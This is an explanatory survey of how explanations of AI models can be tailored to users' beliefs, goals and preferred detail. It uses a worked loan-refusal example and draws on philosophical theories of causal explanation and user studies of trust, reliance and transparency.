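# Tailoring explanations of AI models to users' beliefs, goals and preferred level of detail

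## What does it mean to tailor an explanation of an AI model?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. To tailor (or personalise) an explanation is to choose its content, detail or form for a particular person or kind of person. Studies of tailoring usually compare tailored explanations with a generic one, which is the same for every user. Tailoring is a topic in explainable AI (XAI), a field that draws on computer science, psychology and design. One of the field's terms is "explainee", which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) uses for the person who receives the explanation.

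Models need explaining because people cannot understand most of them directly. People can trace a small decision tree by hand but not a deep neural network, so researchers use a second method to find out why the network gave a particular output. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report that the field has traditionally used "interpretability" for models that people can follow unaided and "explainability" for these secondary methods, though many authors use the words interchangeably. There is also a legal reason to explain models, since the European Union's data protection regulation entitles people affected by automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, point out that an explanation can be correct and complete but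 still mean little to the person who receives it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations on users. Of these, 51 covered only local explanations, seven covered only global ones, and 15 covered both. Most of what researchers know about users' reactions therefore concerns local explanations.

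### One refusal, explained several ways

Suppose a bank uses a model that declines applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income or who missed a payment in the past year, and approves everyone else. One applicant has debts of 46% of income and no missed payments, so the model declines the loan. Real credit models are much more complex, but this one is simple enough that a reader can check any explanation against it.

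The most common type of explanation ranks or scores the model's inputs, and appears in 44 of the 73 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, explains one prediction at a time. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), LIME samples inputs close to the original, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Inputs with large coefficients in that formula count as important. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the prediction being explained among the inputs.

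For the loan, the contributions are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose 30% of the bank's applicants have debts above the limit, 10% have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The model then declines 37% of applicants overall (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). It is certain to decline this applicant, which leaves 63 percentage points to divide between the two inputs. If the debts are revealed first, the chance of being declined rises from 37% to 100%, and the payment record adds nothing. If the payment record is revealed first, the chance falls to 30%, and the debts then raise it by 70 points. SHAP averages each input's contribution over the two orders.

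| Input | Applicant's value | Contribution to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Debts as a share of income | 46% | +66.5 points |
| Missed payments in the past year | None | −3.5 points |

These scores are correct, and a data scientist might want them. But the applicant could not work out the 40% limit from them, and someone who hopes to apply again needs to know that limit. The score for the clean payment record also depends on how many other customers missed payments, which few applicants would guess. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites research in which users often misread the size of such scores and confused local with global explanations.

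In plain words, the bank might write this to the applicant:

> We declined your application because your debts come to 46% of your income and our limit is 40%. Your payment record did not count against you. We would have approved the loan if your debts had been at or below 40% of your income.

The loan officer who handles the case could use something else:

> The application fails only the debt test (46% against a limit of 40%). It passes the payment test. It's worth checking the income and debt figures before you write to the applicant, because a corrected ratio of 40% or less would reverse the result.

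And an auditor who wants to know whether the bank treats its customers lawfully needs the rule itself:

> The model declines an applicant if debts exceed 40% of income or if the applicant missed a payment in the past year. It uses no other input. This applicant met only the debt condition. The result is the same whether debts are 41% or 90% of income.

All three texts are sound, meaning that everything they say about the model is true, but only the auditor's is complete. The bank's letter to the applicant is a contrastive explanation, which cites what made the difference between refusal and approval. It is incomplete because it doesn't warn applicants that they will be refused again if they pay down the debts but miss a payment along the way.

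### What the explanation fits, and who does the fitting

An explanation can be tailored to what a person knows and believes. For example, a loan applicant who wrongly believes a late payment three years ago led to their rejection needs to be told that it played no part. An explanation can also be tailored to a person's goals, since the applicant wants to get a loan next time, while the loan officer wants to catch mistakes. It can also take into account traits and stated preferences, such as a dislike of percentages, an enjoyment of effortful thinking, or a request for short answers. These can conflict, for example when an auditor asks for one-line summaries but needs more detail to audit the model. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) treats users' preferences and performance as separate objectives that a personalising system has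 to balance.

Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, say that an explanation can be adjusted in its complexity, the information it includes, and its presentation (such as numbers, colours, ordinary language or logical notation). As an example of choosing information, they describe a diagnostic system that explains itself by showing similar past patients. For a paediatrician, it could show patients who were children.

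A designer, a system or the user can make these choices. A designer can make them in advance for a group, as the bank did above with one text per role. Schneider and Handali consider this potentially crude, because sorting people into experts and non-experts ignores the different kinds of expertise they have. A system can make the choices for an individual, but it needs a user model, which is a stored estimate of what that user knows, wants or is like. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, explains that such systems adapt because there is no typical user and one user's needs change over time. Users can also choose for themselves, by setting the number of features displayed or asking for more detail.

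Answering questions takes effort from the user, while a system that infers the answers must collect personal data, some of it highly sensitive, such as an estimate of intelligence. Schneider and Handali also raise a fairness problem, because some people may get worse explanations than others. They found that earlier work had personalised explanations almost only where the model's task was already personal, as in product recommendation. In those cases, the data needed to tailor the explanation was already available. A credit file, by contrast, records debts and payments but doesn't indicate whether the applicant is comfortable with percentages.

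Language models have made tailored explanations easier to write. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports an interview with an expert who called personalisation in explainable AI (XAI) "virtually non-existent" and thought generative AI could produce explanations ranging from one for a five-year-old to technical formulas. This comment does not show whether that variety helps anyone.

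Attempts to tailor explanations are much older than language models. In the 1970s, MYCIN, an expert system (a program built from hand-written rules) that advised doctors on infections, let its users type WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it answered by translating the relevant rules into English. MYCIN did not adjust its answers to the user, though GUIDON, a later teaching program built on it, sorted students into four levels from beginner to expert. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, first published in 1982, went further with a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Every concept in the program's chain of causes had a complexity score. The program mentioned concepts between the user's level and two points above it, plus any that were important enough to override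 the rule. A request for more detail raised the upper limit by another two points. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program named one step in between, high blood calcium. For a user at level 6, it named four, including the activity of bone-destroying cells. Work on explanation slowed after the expert systems, and when it revived, Miller complained that most researchers relied on their own intuition of a good explanation. His review surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and reintroduced to the field, among much else, the idea that people explain things in light of what they think the listener believes.

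### What studies measure

Wallis and Shortliffe reported no test with users. Later researchers have run many, and Kim and colleagues counted 30 separate qualities measured across 77 user studies. The most common was trust in the system (46 studies), followed by understanding of the system (31), satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20). Their search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which inflates the top two figures, but the count for performance is still strikingly low. The table gives the outcomes that matter most for tailoring, with an example of each from the loan case.

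| Outcome | What a study records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of the explanation | "I was happy with the reasons I received." |
| Trust | Users' attitude to the system | "I would be comfortable using this model." |
| Perceived understanding | How well users say they understand | "I know how the model decides." |
| Actual understanding | Answers to questions about the system | Would it approve debts of 38% with one missed payment? (No.) |
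| Appropriate reliance | Whether users follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Does the officer overturn only those refusals that rest on outdated figures? |
| Task performance | The quality or speed of the work | What share of the officer's approved borrowers repay? |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Good performance does not prove appropriate reliance. If a model is right nine times in ten, an officer who accepts all its advice will also be right nine times in ten, without telling good advice from bad.

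A more basic problem with ratings is that people may be satisfied with an explanation that contains no useful information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. During practice, one group received useful explanations (this person has a long lifespan, so should file later), another received empty ones (this age yields the most benefits), and a third received none. All then took a test without help. The group given useful explanations was off by 2.52 years on average and the group given empty ones by 3.05, yet both were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The group given no explanations was off by 2.87 years. Its difference from the useful-explanation group was statistically significant for the bonus money participants earned, but not for the error. Participants' satisfaction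 with the practice session did correlate with their test scores, so they may partly have been rating their own success.

Users' ratings of their own understanding need the same caution. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users lowered these ratings after taking a test. Truss and colleagues recently showed 128 people charts of model explanations, with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. This is good evidence of how people felt, but the study did not objectively measure their mental models, meaning their internal pictures of how the system works. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) shows one way to combine subjective and objective measures. Its participants rated their own comprehension and also had to use the explanations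 to pick the most accurate of three models.

Even a correct mental model may not lead to better decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues argued in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that users' ratings and tests of their mental models are both poor predictors of how well a person and an AI will perform together. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues had earlier recommended, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), evaluating the person and the machine as one system.

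In experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations that raised people's confidence or earned high ratings did not always improve their accuracy. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw an explanation, accuracy was almost unchanged at 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of five. In another experiment, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers held at 60%. Explanations by a language model earned the highest ratings for understanding and clarity, and also raised accuracy to 72.5%, from 48.5% with the answer alone. Perhaps a verbal argument is easier to check line by line than a description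 of shapes. Even with those explanations, though, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers.

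## Why should an explanation depend on what the listener already knows?

Any event has more causes than anyone could list, so an explanation has to leave most of them out. The bank in the loan example refused the applicant because of her debts, but also because she applied, because the bank had adopted a 40% limit, and because no employee overruled the model. One long-standing view is that speakers should leave out whatever the listener already knows, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to make that idea precise.

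### The unspoken "rather than"

Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, follows Germund Hesslow in holding that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". A good answer cites whatever differs between the actual case and the alternative the questioner has in mind. Hilton gives the example of why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the questioner means "rather than fight on with conventional weapons", the answer might cite the enormous losses the Allies expected from taking one Pacific island after another. If the questioner means "rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer might be that the United States had no reason in 1945 to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was also necessary for the bombing, but it doesn't help answer the question about conventional weapons, because the two countries would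 have been at war either way. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a similar requirement for explanations, called the difference condition.

When the questioner names no alternative, people tend to compare the event with the normal case, an idea that Hilton takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. A train might not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if the rail had been straight. If trains of that weight usually pass safely at that speed, people blame the bent rail. Hilton and the psychologist Ben Slugoski call this the abnormal conditions focus model. It also fits the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in 1986 when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The explosion also needed oxygen, but every safe launch does too, so people cite the failed seals, which set the disaster apart.

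What counts as normal depends on what people already know about the world. In one of Hilton and Slugoski's experiments, participants read that Sally bought something at a supermarket, that almost everyone buys something there, that Sally does so in almost every other supermarket, and that she nearly always has in the past. They concluded that there was nothing special about Sally or the supermarket. Other participants read that Ralph tripped over Linda while dancing, with matching information about other dancers and other occasions. They thought there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. The pattern of information was the same, but people already know that most shoppers buy things and that most dancers don't trip over their partners.

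### Explaining as conversation

A contrast narrows the list of causes but can still leave several to choose from. Hilton argues that the choice follows the rules of conversation, because explaining is a form of conversation. Miller makes the point with grammar: someone explains something to someone. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and Hilton applies all four maxims to Challenger. A listener who already knows that the cold played a part learns more from hearing about the seals. Someone who knows nothing about rockets can't see why "because it was cold" is relevant until they are told that cold makes rubber inflexible. The engineers' term "O-rings" is unclear to anyone who doesn't know it means the seals.

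Hilton separates working out what caused an event from "tuning" the explanation to a particular question and listener. An investigator who has fully worked out why the seals failed can cite the cold to someone who asks why this launch failed and earlier ones didn't. She still believes the seals were faulty, and she should still have them redesigned.

Two of Hilton's experiments support this separation, using stories by Einhorn and Hogarth. In one story, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. When participants learned that this was a routine factory test, they rated "the hammer hit it" as less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. In the other story, a worker blames his lung cancer on his factory. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, their belief in the explanation also fell. In a third experiment, by Hilton and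 Knott, a man stops at a restaurant. Participants found the fact that he had money in his pocket more informative and relevant if they already knew he was hungry.

In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) studied whether people produce different explanations for different listeners. Participants read about George, who was charged with assault, and explained the charge to partners who knew different facts. In the first experiment, speakers tended to cite the necessary condition that their partner did not know about. The second experiment repeated this result and also showed that speakers changed their explanations when they believed their partners had different knowledge of the same event.

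That comparison matters because, as *Unconfounding Common Ground* points out, a simpler theory may explain the results of a study on shared knowledge if the information itself changes between conditions. A good experiment therefore holds the information constant and varies only whether the two people share it. The second experiment nearly does this. It also compared people who scored high and low on self-monitoring, a measure of how much people adjust their behaviour to the social situation. Some researchers had expected high scorers to tailor their explanations more, but if anything high scorers tailored them less.

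### An exact definition

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008; first published 2005) defines what makes something an explanation for a particular listener. It represents the listener's knowledge as an epistemic state, the set of situations she thinks possible. A causal model states in equations how each variable depends on the others. The bank's model needs only one equation: the bank declines anyone who fails the debt test or the payment test.

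Suppose a new loan officer knows this rule and sees that the model declined an application, but has not opened the file. For all she knows, the applicant had excessive debts, a missed payment, or both. The table applies Halpern and Pearl's four conditions to the statement "the applicant's debts are 46% of income".

| Condition | What it requires | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| EX1 | The event happens in every situation that the listener thinks possible | She knows that the model declined the loan |
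| EX2 | Wherever the cited fact is true, it is a cause of the event | In every situation with debts of 46%, the debts cause the refusal |
| EX3 | The explanation has no superfluous parts | "Debts of 46% and a clean payment record" would fail, because the debts are enough |
| EX4 | The listener thinks the cited fact may be true and may be false | For all she knows, debts are 35% and the applicant missed a payment |

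EX2 needs care when the applicant fails both tests, because the model would have declined the loan even if the debts had been lower. Halpern and Pearl still count the debts as a cause, because the debts would have been enough for the model to decline the loan if the payment record had been clean.

"The applicant missed a payment" also passes all four tests, although it is false, because the definition covers everything that could explain the refusal given what the officer knows. Halpern and Pearl point out that one can easily add a requirement that the explanation be true. The officer should then hear the debt figure. If she already knew that the payment record was clean, she could work out that the debts were over the limit, so telling her that would explain nothing, although she still wouldn't know the exact figure.

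The applicant, by contrast, knows her debts and her payment record but not the bank's rule. For listeners like her, Halpern and Pearl offer a more general definition, in which an explanation pairs a statement about the causal model with a fact. Here the statement would be the rule and the fact would be her debts. But EX4 still requires her not to know the fact, and she does, so the general definition, read strictly, gives her no explanation. This is strange, because Halpern and Pearl open their paper with a similar case, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If the person asking already knows that he worked with asbestos for years, they need to hear how asbestos is connected with cancer.

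One way around the problem is to add the bank's rule to the model as a variable and let explanations cite it. According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a modeller can represent uncertainty about the causal model as uncertainty about one extra variable, whose value determines which model is correct. The applicant would be refused under every rule she thinks possible. The actual rule causes the refusal wherever it applies, because she would have got the loan under a 50% limit. It has no superfluous parts, and she didn't already know it. So the rule, unlike her own debt figure, explains the refusal to her.

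Later versions of the definition also depend on what the listener knows. Halpern revised it slightly in 2016, as *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) notes. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller extended it to questions of the form "why this rather than that?"

False beliefs cause more trouble. If the applicant is certain that her debts are only 35% of her income, she does not consider the true figure possible, so EX4 rules it out as an explanation. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, avoid this problem by defining explanation in terms of how a listener revises her beliefs. On their account, a statement explains an event to someone if accepting it would lead her to believe that the event happened while keeping her beliefs consistent. The statement may conflict with what she believed before, so the bank can explain the refusal by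 correcting her figure. Whether people accept such corrections depends on how they weigh new claims against prior beliefs.

### Explanation as a useful message

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) accept EX1 but reject the other three conditions as strict requirements. Suppose a neighbour's thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. If only the thatch does, "because the roof was thatched" is clearly the right thing to tell him. But EX2 forbids this explanation, because Bob thinks the drought alone might have been responsible.

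Instead of setting conditions, Harding and colleagues model a speaker and a listener who reason about each other:

1. A literal listener hears "because X", discards every situation in which X did not cause the event, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.
2. The speaker anticipates this. She chooses message *m* with a probability proportional to exp(β[U(*m*) − C(*m*)]). U is how well the listener will act after hearing the message, C is the effort of producing and understanding it, and β is how reliably she picks the best option.
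3. A more sophisticated listener reasons backwards from her choice. He multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability that she would have said *m* in it, and rescales the results.

The quality of an explanation is then how much better the listener acts with it than without it. This quality depends on the listener's aims. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) found across twelve experimental conditions that people like explanations that point to the best available action.

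Even the literal listener learns more from an explanation than its words state. Alice comes home from Rome with a tan, and Bob asks why. He knows that a tan requires either a tanning salon or a sunny stay in Rome, so five combinations of Rome, sunshine and salon are possible. "Because I was in Rome" leaves two, both with sunshine, since Rome could not otherwise have caused the tan. Halpern and Pearl treat a similar answer as only a partial explanation because the listener may think the weather could have been bad, so in their framework the full explanation has to mention the sun. Like Bob, the applicant who knows her debts but not the rule can infer more than she is told. She learns nothing new about her finances from "Because of your debts," but she can rule out every version of the model in which debts don't matter.

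Step 3 explains why a speaker should sometimes repeat a cause that the listener already knows. Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. He will apologise for being late, but wants to mention the birthday only if he has to. The right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1, so without help his expected value is 0. If Alice has time to name only one cause and says "because you were late", her words taken literally add nothing to what Bob knows, but he can infer that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He then makes the right apology, so the explanation is worth 1. Similarly, a refused applicant might know that her debts counted against her and wonder whether an old late payment did too. If the bank's letter mentions only her debts,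 she can infer that the late payment didn't count, provided that the bank would have mentioned it if it had.

Harding and colleagues also derive the preference for abnormal causes, and show that it should sometimes reverse. A speaker who doesn't know what the listener plans to do assumes that the listener wants to know which factor is worth changing. Each factor's score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose an applicant fails both of the bank's tests, and the letter has room for only one reason. As before, 30% of applicants have debts over the limit, 10% have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated. The table compares the bank's rule with a more lenient one.

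| Rule | Score for debts | Score for payment record | Reason to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline if the applicant fails either test | 90% | 70% | Debts (the more common failing) |
| Decline only if the applicant fails both tests | 10% | 30% | Missed payment (the rarer failing) |

Under the bank's actual rule, for example, changing the debts affects only the 90% of applicants with a clean payment record. Harding and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which people's choices show the same reversal. The abnormal conditions model therefore works best for events like the train crash, which needed several conditions together.

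*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a similar model with people's choices. In its scenarios, Alice is leading Bob to a shop when he asks why they are going this way. The main street may be closed for a parade, one of the two shops may be closed, the bank workers may be on strike, and Alice may need cash. The model infers Bob's beliefs from his question and from any earlier turns that he didn't question. It then chooses true statements that will reduce his present and future surprise. Longer explanations are penalized, and there is an extra penalty, called a "social cost", for telling Bob things he knows. In the study, 100 people ticked the statements that Alice should make, and the researchers fitted several versions of the model to these choices across 15 scenarios. In the table, an r² of 1 would mean that the model accounted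 for all the variation in the choices.

| Version of the model | r² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice always assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores Bob's future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost for repeating what Bob knows | 0.51 |

People clearly avoided redundant statements. The evidence that they worked out what Bob in particular believed is much weaker, because a fixed assumption about him did almost as well. However, the scenarios offered few clues to his beliefs, and people may use better clues when they have them. The study also had no real listener, so it can't show whether the chosen explanations would have helped anyone.

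### From people to machines

People tailor explanations to each other, but this does not prove that machines should. Miller cites an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Experiments cited by Harding and colleagues suggest another reason. In these experiments, listeners drew conclusions about what caused an event based on which cause a speaker chose to mention. If applicants read automated letters in the same way, a letter that uses a fixed rule to select a single reason could lead them to think that nothing else counted against them. But the experiments involved human speakers, and people may read a form letter less charitably.

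Some of the reasons people tailor explanations to each other apply less well to software. People keep explanations short partly because speaking takes effort, whereas software can produce text with almost none, though reading it still takes time. Repetition may also cause less offence when it comes from software. Telling a friend what she already knows can seem condescending, but few applicants would take offence at a letter that repeats their own debt figure.

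Human speakers may also be poor examples to copy because they misjudge what their listeners know. Shvo and colleagues illustrate the risk with three housemates and a wet floor. Bob knows that the roof has a hole but slept through the rain, while Tom saw the rain but doesn't know about the hole. Mary tells Bob about the rain and Tom about the hole. If she had mixed up who knew what, neither would have understood why the floor was wet. Shvo and colleagues note that Halpern and Pearl do not discuss whether the explainer's beliefs about the listener are adequate.

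The experiments with George and with Alice's detours show that speakers act on their beliefs about a listener, but they do not test how often those beliefs are right. Horton and Gerrig suggest in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* that speakers may not keep a special record of what they share with each listener, and may rely on ordinary memory instead. A system serving a new customer has no memories of that customer to draw on.

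*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Zhou, Besch and colleagues, provides some evidence of how well people write for a listener who knows less than they do. Fifty participants saw complete maps and wrote 1,200 messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure, knowing that the partner could see only a small area at a time. The researchers used a language model and a simulated traveller to estimate how useful each message would be. In one poor message, the participant told the partner to head for the top right of the map as best they could, whereas a good one described the boxes and walls where the partner should turn.

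Other participants rated a sample of messages, and a further 150 used them to find the treasure. Their routes were about eight steps shorter on average than those of people without a message. Each improvement in message quality, from bad to medium to good, shortened the route by about another 3.7 steps and raised helpfulness ratings by about 18 points. Here, ratings and performance improved together, although the gain in performance varied between maps. The results support writing for someone who can't see the map. They don't show that each reader needs a different message, because everyone had the same limited view.

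When it is unclear what a reader knows, leaving out a fact she needs can do more harm than repeating one she already knows. If a bank wrongly assumes that an applicant knows her debt ratio and tells her only the limit, she still won't know why it refused her. If it tells her both and she already knew one, she loses a few seconds. Mary could likewise tell both housemates about the rain and the hole. The bank's letter in the loan example gives both facts, and because the rule is so simple, tailoring the letter further would add little. But a real credit model may use hundreds of inputs, and a letter that filled every possible gap in an applicant's knowledge would be too long to read.

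## How do prior beliefs change the way people judge and use explanations?

A letter explaining a loan rejection can give the applicant every fact she lacks and still not convince her. Suppose she is sure that she was rejected because of a late payment three years ago. When the bank writes that her debts were the reason, she compares that explanation with her own and may conclude that the letter is wrong or incomplete. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how people choose between rival explanations in general. Experiments with algorithms have since examined what happens when a system's output surprises its users, and when an explanation contradicts them while they are making a decision.

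### Coherence, simplicity and probability

The philosopher Paul Thagard holds that people accept an explanation when it fits well with their other beliefs. He first published this theory of explanatory coherence in 1989. The table paraphrases its seven principles as Thagard (1997) states them in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If one proposition coheres with another, the second coheres with the first. The same goes for incoherence. |
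| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any other hypotheses it needs in order to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are. |
| Analogy | Similar explanations of similar facts support each other. |
| Data priority | Observations have some credibility of their own. |
| Contradiction | Contradictory propositions incohere. |
| Competition | Two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together. |
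| Acceptability | How acceptable a proposition is depends on how well it coheres with the rest. It suffers if it explains only a few of many relevant observations. |

Competition between explanations matters most for someone who already has a theory. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped kill the dinosaurs, but Thagard notes that scientists treat the two hypotheses as rivals because each would explain the extinction. The applicant may likewise treat "my debts" and "my late payment" as rivals. A letter that mentions only her debts doesn't rule out her own theory about the late payment, but adding that the late payment played no part would contradict it directly.

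Thagard also wrote a program, ECHO, that works out which propositions to accept. Each proposition has an activation, *a*, between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Coherent pairs have a link with a positive weight, by default 0.04, and incoherent pairs have one with a weight of −0.06. A special unit with a fixed activation of 1 supports the observations. The program then repeats three steps until the values stop changing:

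1. It multiplies the activation of each neighbour by the weight of the link and adds up the results to get a net input, *n*.
2. It reduces the proposition's old activation by 5%.
3. It adds *n*(1 − *a*) if the input is positive, or *n*(*a* + 1) if it is negative.

Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the theory in 1993. In one of their stories, which Lombrozo (2007) describes in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Cheryl has felt tired, gained weight and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy could explain all three symptoms, or she could have glandular fever, have stopped exercising and have a virus. Participants rated pregnancy well above the three-part explanation, whether they were judging how probable or how good each explanation was. ECHO ranks them the same way. In a simple network with the default weights, pregnancy settles at about 0.70 and each of the three rivals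 at about −0.29, because all three symptoms support pregnancy and only one supports each rival.

This result fits Thagard's theory, but it also fits a simpler theory that people pick the more likely explanation. If each of the four conditions affected one person in ten, independently of the others, pregnancy would be a hundred times as likely as the other three together. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how probable each condition was, and Lombrozo points out that multiplying these estimates made the complex explanation less likely than the simple one in every story.

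To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo invented diseases that could explain an alien's two symptoms and told participants how common each disease was. One disease caused both symptoms, while two others caused one symptom each. In an experiment with 144 students, the single disease always affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, but the frequency of the other two varied between groups. In the most extreme group, they affected 610 and 620 aliens, so an alien was about ten times as likely to have both as to have the single disease. More than a third of that group still found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

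As a group, participants behaved as though simplicity alone made an explanation about four times as likely (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The table shows what this factor implies.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chance of the single disease | Chance after multiplying the odds by four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 57% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% |

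The participants took the frequencies into account, since fewer of them chose the single disease as it became relatively less likely. But they started from a belief that favoured a single disease, and needed stronger evidence to choose otherwise. Most could also do the arithmetic, as 69% solved a similar problem correctly. Each person gave only one answer, so the factor of four describes the group and may not describe any individual.

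In another of Lombrozo's experiments, people who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its cause was. Their choice seems to have distorted their memory of the evidence. In a further experiment, unambiguous information that the complex explanation was likelier overrode the preference for simplicity. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are related. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for simplicity when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. The preference was only modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

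Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that the preference has a sensible origin, because diseases are rare and having one is generally more likely than having two. That reasoning doesn't apply to credit models, which may well use hundreds of inputs. If applicants use it anyway, they may find a letter that names one reason more believable than an accurate letter that names five. But people have no prior beliefs about minttels, so these experiments cannot show how people treat an explanation that contradicts their beliefs about a particular system.

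### When a system's output is a surprise

A user who expects one result and gets another has a reason to look for an explanation. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how much explanation such users want, using a real online course where certificates depended on the grades. Students submitted an essay, graded their own work, and received grades from several other students. An algorithm combined these, correcting for graders who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. The idea came from a university class in which teaching assistants had graded inconsistently. The students calmed down when they heard that the instructor would correct the grades, but they became upset again when they saw their original and corrected grades side by side.

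Of 120 learners who took part, 103 had usable data. Kizilcec randomly assigned them to three levels of transparency:

- Low (39 learners): the final grade, which the page described simply as the grade from their peers.
- Medium (34 learners): the grade and a paragraph saying that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for graders' bias and accuracy.
- High (30 learners): the same paragraph, plus each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

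A grade counted as a disappointment if it was more than two points below the learner's own. Right after seeing their grade, learners said how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Their trust score was the average of the four answers, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Transparency | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after an expected grade | Difference |
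|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.01 standard deviations (p = 0.003) |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | None (p = 0.95) |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.08 standard deviations (p = 0.006) |

Disappointed learners trusted the system less overall, but how much less depended on the level of transparency. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.035) and accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Transparency had no significant effect on average (p = 0.42), so researchers who ignored expectations would have concluded that it made no difference.

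Kizilcec suggests that people who get what they expected barely read the explanation, while disappointed people search it for a justification. A fair procedure provides one, but a list of raw grades may confuse them or draw their attention back to the bad result. The study doesn't show which of these happens, although learners said they understood the grading better at the medium level than at the high one.

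With three levels and two kinds of grade, the 103 people fell into six groups averaging about 17 each, so the individual means are uncertain. Kizilcec tested the gap at each level but reported no separate test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 among disappointed learners. He also did not assign disappointment at random, and people who overrate their own essays may differ in other ways from people who don't. The outcome was entirely self-reported, so the experiment shows how learners felt about the system, not whether they could predict its grades or decide sensibly whether to contest one.

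Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found a similar dependence on expectations with a different system. Their "E-meter" estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words. Everyone saw a dial move as they typed. The more transparent version also coloured each word according to its score, which revealed nearly everything about how the system worked.

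In the first study, 12 students thought aloud while writing about an emotional experience. Some of those who saw only the dial were baffled, and one wondered whether it was responding at random. The colours reassured one student who had thought the system inaccurate, because they showed her that it had scored "my best friend" as positive in a sentence about her best friend's arrest. Another student had worked out his own explanation of the dial, and the paper takes its title from his complaint that the colours did not fit it.

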